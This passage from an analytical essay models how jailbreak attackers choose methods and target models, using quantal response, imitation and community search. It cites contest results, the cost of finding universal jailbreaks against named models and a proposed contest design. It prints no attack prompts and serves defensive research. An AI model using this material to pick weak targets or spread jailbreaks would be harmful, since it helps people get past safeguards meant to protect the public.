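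Grouping would also represent the effect of a block more accurately. Blocking one prompt can leave close variations that still work, whereas guarding an airport gate doesn't leave dozens of similar gates open beside it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions based on the same mechanisms. Han and Zhu similarly distinguish a prompt whose close variations would still work from one whose whole neighbourhood is safe.

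If the targets are AI models, attackers can choose from a short, public list. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could shop around for a model that will help them, since the cost of breaking the leading models varied more than a hundredfold in their tests. Each company can protect only its own model, so it succeeds when an attacker gives up and moves to another company's model, even though the public may be no safer.

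### What each model predicts after a block

Suppose a forum lists three methods. Method A works 30% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and they have 60, 10 and 30 votes. The developer then blocks A completely, and nobody has changed a vote yet.

The table shows how 100 attempts would divide between the methods. The quantal response attacker knows the success rates, values a success at 1 and a failure at 0, and has λ = 10. The SUQR attacker scores methods by visible cues. Each vote adds 0.03, and a very long prompt, which only A needs, subtracts 1. The imitator chooses each method in proportion to its votes.

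| Attacker | A, B and C before the block | A, B and C just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Quantal response | 67, 24, 9 | 9, 67, 24 |
| SUQR | 37, 22, 41 | 37, 22, 41 |
| Imitation | 60, 10, 30 | 60, 10, 30 |

Perfectly rational attackers all move to B at once. Under quantal response, most attackers move, but a few keep trying A even though it no longer works. The other two types of attacker carry on as before, because the block hasn't changed anything they look at. When the votes change, imitators may well switch to C, which works half as often as B but has three times the votes. If they then vote for the method they just used, C's lead will grow.

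Perfectly rational attackers can react slowly to a block if nobody tells them about it, so a slow reaction isn't enough to show imitation. A method that works 30% of the time fails ten times in a row only 3% of the time, so someone using it should suspect a block quite soon. At the 3% success rate of the Gray Swan contests, ten failures in a row are normal, and it takes about 100 before bad luck alone would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. An attacker who follows instance-based learning would also react slowly, because he still remembers his old successes.

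People who have failed many times with A while the forum still recommends it can help distinguish rational learning from imitation, because a rational learner would stop using A and an imitator would keep using it.

### What the existing records can check

Nobody appears to have published a fit of quantal response, SUQR or prospect theory to logs of human jailbreak or prompt-injection attempts, though a company may have done it privately or a contest report may include one that is hard to find. In the closest published work, *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) studies jailbreaking but uses quantal response to describe the replies of the AI model under attack, and Piet and colleagues assumed their voting rules rather than estimating them.

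The attempt counts from the injection contest allow a rough check of quantal response. The success rate was 8 percentage points higher against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini received about 1.6 times as many attempts. If the payoff is the probability of success, a λ of about 6 reproduces that ratio. But Gemini received slightly fewer attempts than the average model, so at least one model that was harder to break received more attempts than Gemini, which no positive λ can produce.

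This counts against quantal response only if participants knew the odds, and most of them probably didn't. Someone who chose noisily based on their own estimates of the odds could still fit the model. Testing this would require each person's sequence of attempts and results, not just totals.

The choice between strategies is even less informative. The best strategy's success rate was only 1.1 percentage points above the average, so with λ at 6, quantal response predicts 7% more attempts for it than for an average strategy. Habit or taste could easily hide such a small difference.

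SUQR and imitation are hard to test with the same contest. Participants couldn't see the models' names, so they had few of the cues a SUQR attacker would follow, and the prizes discouraged sharing. JailbreakChat's archived pages do show the votes visitors could follow, but not which jailbreaks those visitors went on to use.

### One attacker or five hundred

The discussion so far covers how one person chooses, but a developer may care more about what the whole community finds. Suppose 500 people search independently, and each has a 1% chance of finding the strongest attack. The probability that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If most people only copy others, leaving 20 independent searchers, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

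Copying also multiplies whatever somebody finds. In the table, the 20 searchers each belong to a group of 25 people who share everything with one another:

| Who searches, and who hears about a success | Probability that anyone finds the attack | Average number of people who end up with it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people, who tell nobody | 99.3% | 5 |
| 20 groups, who tell only their own members | 18% | 5 |
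| 20 groups, who tell everyone | 18% | 91 |
| 500 people, who tell everyone | 99.3% | 497 |

In both of the first two communities, an average of five people have the attack, but the difference between the communities matters a great deal to a developer who fears the first success. The worst case is a community whose members search separately and then publish what they find, which is roughly what a contest with a public write-up would produce.

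The 99.3% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguards have no such weakness, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the community succeeds only half the time, and adding more people would hardly help. Uneven skill, by contrast, raises the community's chance. If ten experts each have a 50% chance and the other 490 people have none, the average is still 1%, but the chance that somebody succeeds is 99.9%. In the records, a few people find most of what works, which suggests that skill is very uneven.

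Noise in individual choices helps a community search. If 500 perfectly rational people had the same information and no ties to break, they would all try the same method. People who often choose a method that looks second-best or worse will together try many more, and one of them may find the best. A group of quite noisy individuals can therefore do almost as well as a perfectly rational attacker who knows every method.

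This doesn't happen in the decoy games of Rahman and colleagues, where a nearly random attacker is weak because he makes only one attack. A jailbreak community makes thousands of attempts, and most of the failures have almost no consequences.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) proves a related result: combined advice from many noisy advisers can lead to better decisions than combined advice from many rational ones. In the paper's example, each adviser has private information about whether to buy or sell a stock, and a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A rational adviser scores 0.5 on average and a noisy one 0.43. Combining the advice of many rational advisers in the best way still scores only 0.5, while doing the same with many noisy ones scores 0.51. Rational advisers say "sell" whether the evidence is weak or strong, but noisy ones say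 it less often when the evidence is weak, so the split in their advice gives information about the strength of the evidence. The gain is small, and the theorem shows only that such cases exist. Jailbreakers have an easier task than the person combining this advice, because they can often see whether an attack has worked.

To forecast how many attempts each safeguard will face, a developer needs a model of individual attackers, such as quantal response or imitation. If she is worried about the first successful jailbreak, she should plan as if the community will find the best available attack, unless she has good evidence that few people are searching independently.

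A developer may still have time to react after a jailbreak spreads. Clymer and colleagues point out that harmless users may find and share a jailbreak that a dangerous person then uses. Their model assumes that dangerous people's projects are independent, which could be false when a jailbreak is shared, so they also simulate one jailbreak suddenly making the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because causing large-scale harm takes a long time even with the AI model's help. A developer who can fix the problem within a month would therefore fix it in time. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that need only one or two answers from the model.

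### Rational about fun or status

A jailbreaker may use a weak method because he enjoys trying something new, or because he wants credit for breaking a model that nobody else has broken. If so, he is perfectly rational, and the analyst has assigned him the wrong payoffs.

This is a good objection to estimating λ from success rates alone. A person who wants to impress others might put most of his attempts into the hardest model, and the estimate would then make him look worse than random. Interviews and the popularity of Gandalf suggest that fun and curiosity matter to many people.

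If the analyst infers the payoffs from the choices, the theory can fit any record of choices. The analyst can explain any change in the use of method C by saying that it became more fun or more boring. Quantal response can fit any single game for much the same reason when the analyst may choose the errors freely.

The idea can still be tested if the analyst specifies the payoffs in advance and something then changes them. Contest organisers could hide the leaderboard from a random half of the participants. If status drives the choice of target, that half should make fewer attempts on the most prestigious models. Organisers could also award the main prize for the number of different models broken instead of the number of successes, which should lead participants who care about money to spread their attempts across more models. People who attack for fun should lose interest in a method once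 they have mastered it, whereas those who want the forbidden answers should keep using it.

Some evidence already suggests that money motivates attackers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme exploited the grading system, which is rational when the grader decides the payment.

### When a program does the attacking

Automation makes failure cheaper still. Timm and colleagues put together 1,000 jailbreaks at random from their building blocks and tested them in July 2026. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as ones that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. This search is roughly an attacker with λ = 0, since it ignores what is likely to work. Experts then chose another 500 combinations:

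| AI model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Unknown | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Unknown | 0 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software. An attacker with that software and no judgement could break the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini, for the price of a few meals. The choice of AI model mattered more than the attacker's skill. Expert judgement raised the success rate from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, but led to no successful attacks on the other two models.

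A jailbreak may exist even if 1,000 random attempts all fail. If those attempts were a representative sample of 100 million combinations, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

A language model could also choose which attack to try next. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) proposes building security games in which language models do the players' reasoning. The formula language models use to pick words gives a reason to expect such players to follow quantal response. A model gives each possible next word a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/t), where t is a setting called temperature. This has the same form as the logit rule, and if the scores were proportional to expected payoffs, λ would be proportional to 1/t.

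Huang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, guess which of two boxes a coloured ball came from. It answered each of 400 versions of the task 20 times. The fitted λ was 8.93 at temperature 1, 13.25 at 0.5, and practically infinite at 0. The choices became more consistent as temperature fell, as the theory predicts. But halving the temperature raised λ by only about half, when it should have doubled it. The model's scores are therefore probably not proportional to payoffs.

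Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four freely downloadable models 144 small games, covering every way to rank the outcomes when two players have two options each. They measured how strongly each model's choices followed the difference in payoff between its options, calculated as if the opponent chose at random. Three of the models followed it about twice as strongly as people did. The fourth, GPT-OSS, reasons before it answers and played closest to the game-theoretic solution, yet its sensitivity to payoffs (λ) was in the human range. Its choices fitted a player who also thinks about what the opponent will do, so a defender who looked only at its λ would underestimate it.

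*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) provides the evidence against quantal response. Seven language models played a bluffing game, and the rate at which they bluffed with a weak hand ranged from 11% to 73%. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own constant rate predicted held-out choices at least as well as quantal response did. Rewording the rules raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, although the payoffs were meant to be the same, while Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59%. Quantal response may have failed partly because the λ estimates used a simplified payoff formula that did not match the actual game. But a single λ can't describe an attacker in all situations if its choices depend on wording as much as GPT-4o-mini's did.

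Two papers point to similar difficulties. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of quantal response to 22 language models in 13 games. They estimated its parameters separately for each game, and no language model was best in every game. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models, more than people, treat likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, which is the S-shaped curve from the metro and poaching games.

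None of these experiments tested how language models choose between jailbreak methods, so it is unknown whether automated attackers would follow quantal response. Whether they share the same errors may matter more than their λ. Five hundred copies of one language model, with the same instructions and a temperature of 0, act almost like a single searcher. Raising the temperature makes them differ, but they still share the model's gaps in knowledge. Five hundred people with different backgrounds, or a mixture of several language models, would probably search more widely.

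### A test around a block

A contest could decide between these models of the attacker if the organisers planned a block in advance:

1. Give participants a fixed list of methods or AI models to choose from, with published points for each success. Record every attempt, its result, and what the participant could see at the time, such as votes and other people's posts.
2. Fit every attacker model to the choices that half of the participants make before the block.
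3. On a date that participants don't know, block one popular option for a random half of the other participants. Leave its votes and description unchanged.
4. Without refitting anything, calculate the probability that each attacker model gives to the choices of those other participants after that date. The best model is the one that gives the highest probability to what they did.

Before a block, the best method is often also the most popular, so quantal response and imitation can fit the same choices equally well. Blocking that method immediately lowers its payoff but not its popularity, so the two models then predict different choices.

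In the forum example, suppose 100 attempts after the block divide into 10 for A, 70 for B and 20 for C. The log-likelihood (higher is better) is −81 under quantal response and −190 under imitation. Imitation would do worse than a model that splits attempts evenly between the three methods, which scores −110. The perfectly rational model scores minus infinity because it assigns zero probability to attempts using A or C, so it needs a small allowance for errors to compete with the others.

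The comparison should also include the rule that did well in the bluffing game, which assumes that everyone keeps choosing each option as often as before. If no other model beats that rule, people are not responding to the block, and the more elaborate models add nothing. Quantal response and the perfectly rational attacker should each have two versions, one that knows the true success rates and one that learns them from the participant's own results. Without the version that learns, a slow reaction would count against rationality even when it only shows that people had not yet noticed the block.

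To separate imitation from other explanations, the organisers could also randomly vary the vote count that participants see for the same method. Votes can't affect whether the method works, so if people choose it more often when they see more votes, they are following others, either because they like to or because they take votes as evidence of success. Showing the true success rates as well would distinguish those two reasons.

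Careless records could invalidate the test. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first analysis, software had replaced one model's empty answers with a default move in more than 99% of its turns in the bluffing game, so the published λ described the default rather than the model's choices. Contest logs could introduce the same error if they count automatic retries as choices. The organisers would also need to know who used a program to write or send attempts. People who work together should count as one group in the statistics, since their choices are not independent.

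Even if one model clearly fit best, it would describe only how individuals choose. To learn about the community, the organisers would have to count how many clearly different methods people tried and record how long each defence lasted before somebody broke it. Allowing sharing in some groups and forbidding it in others would show how far copying reduces the number of independent searchers, which was an assumption in the example of 500 people.
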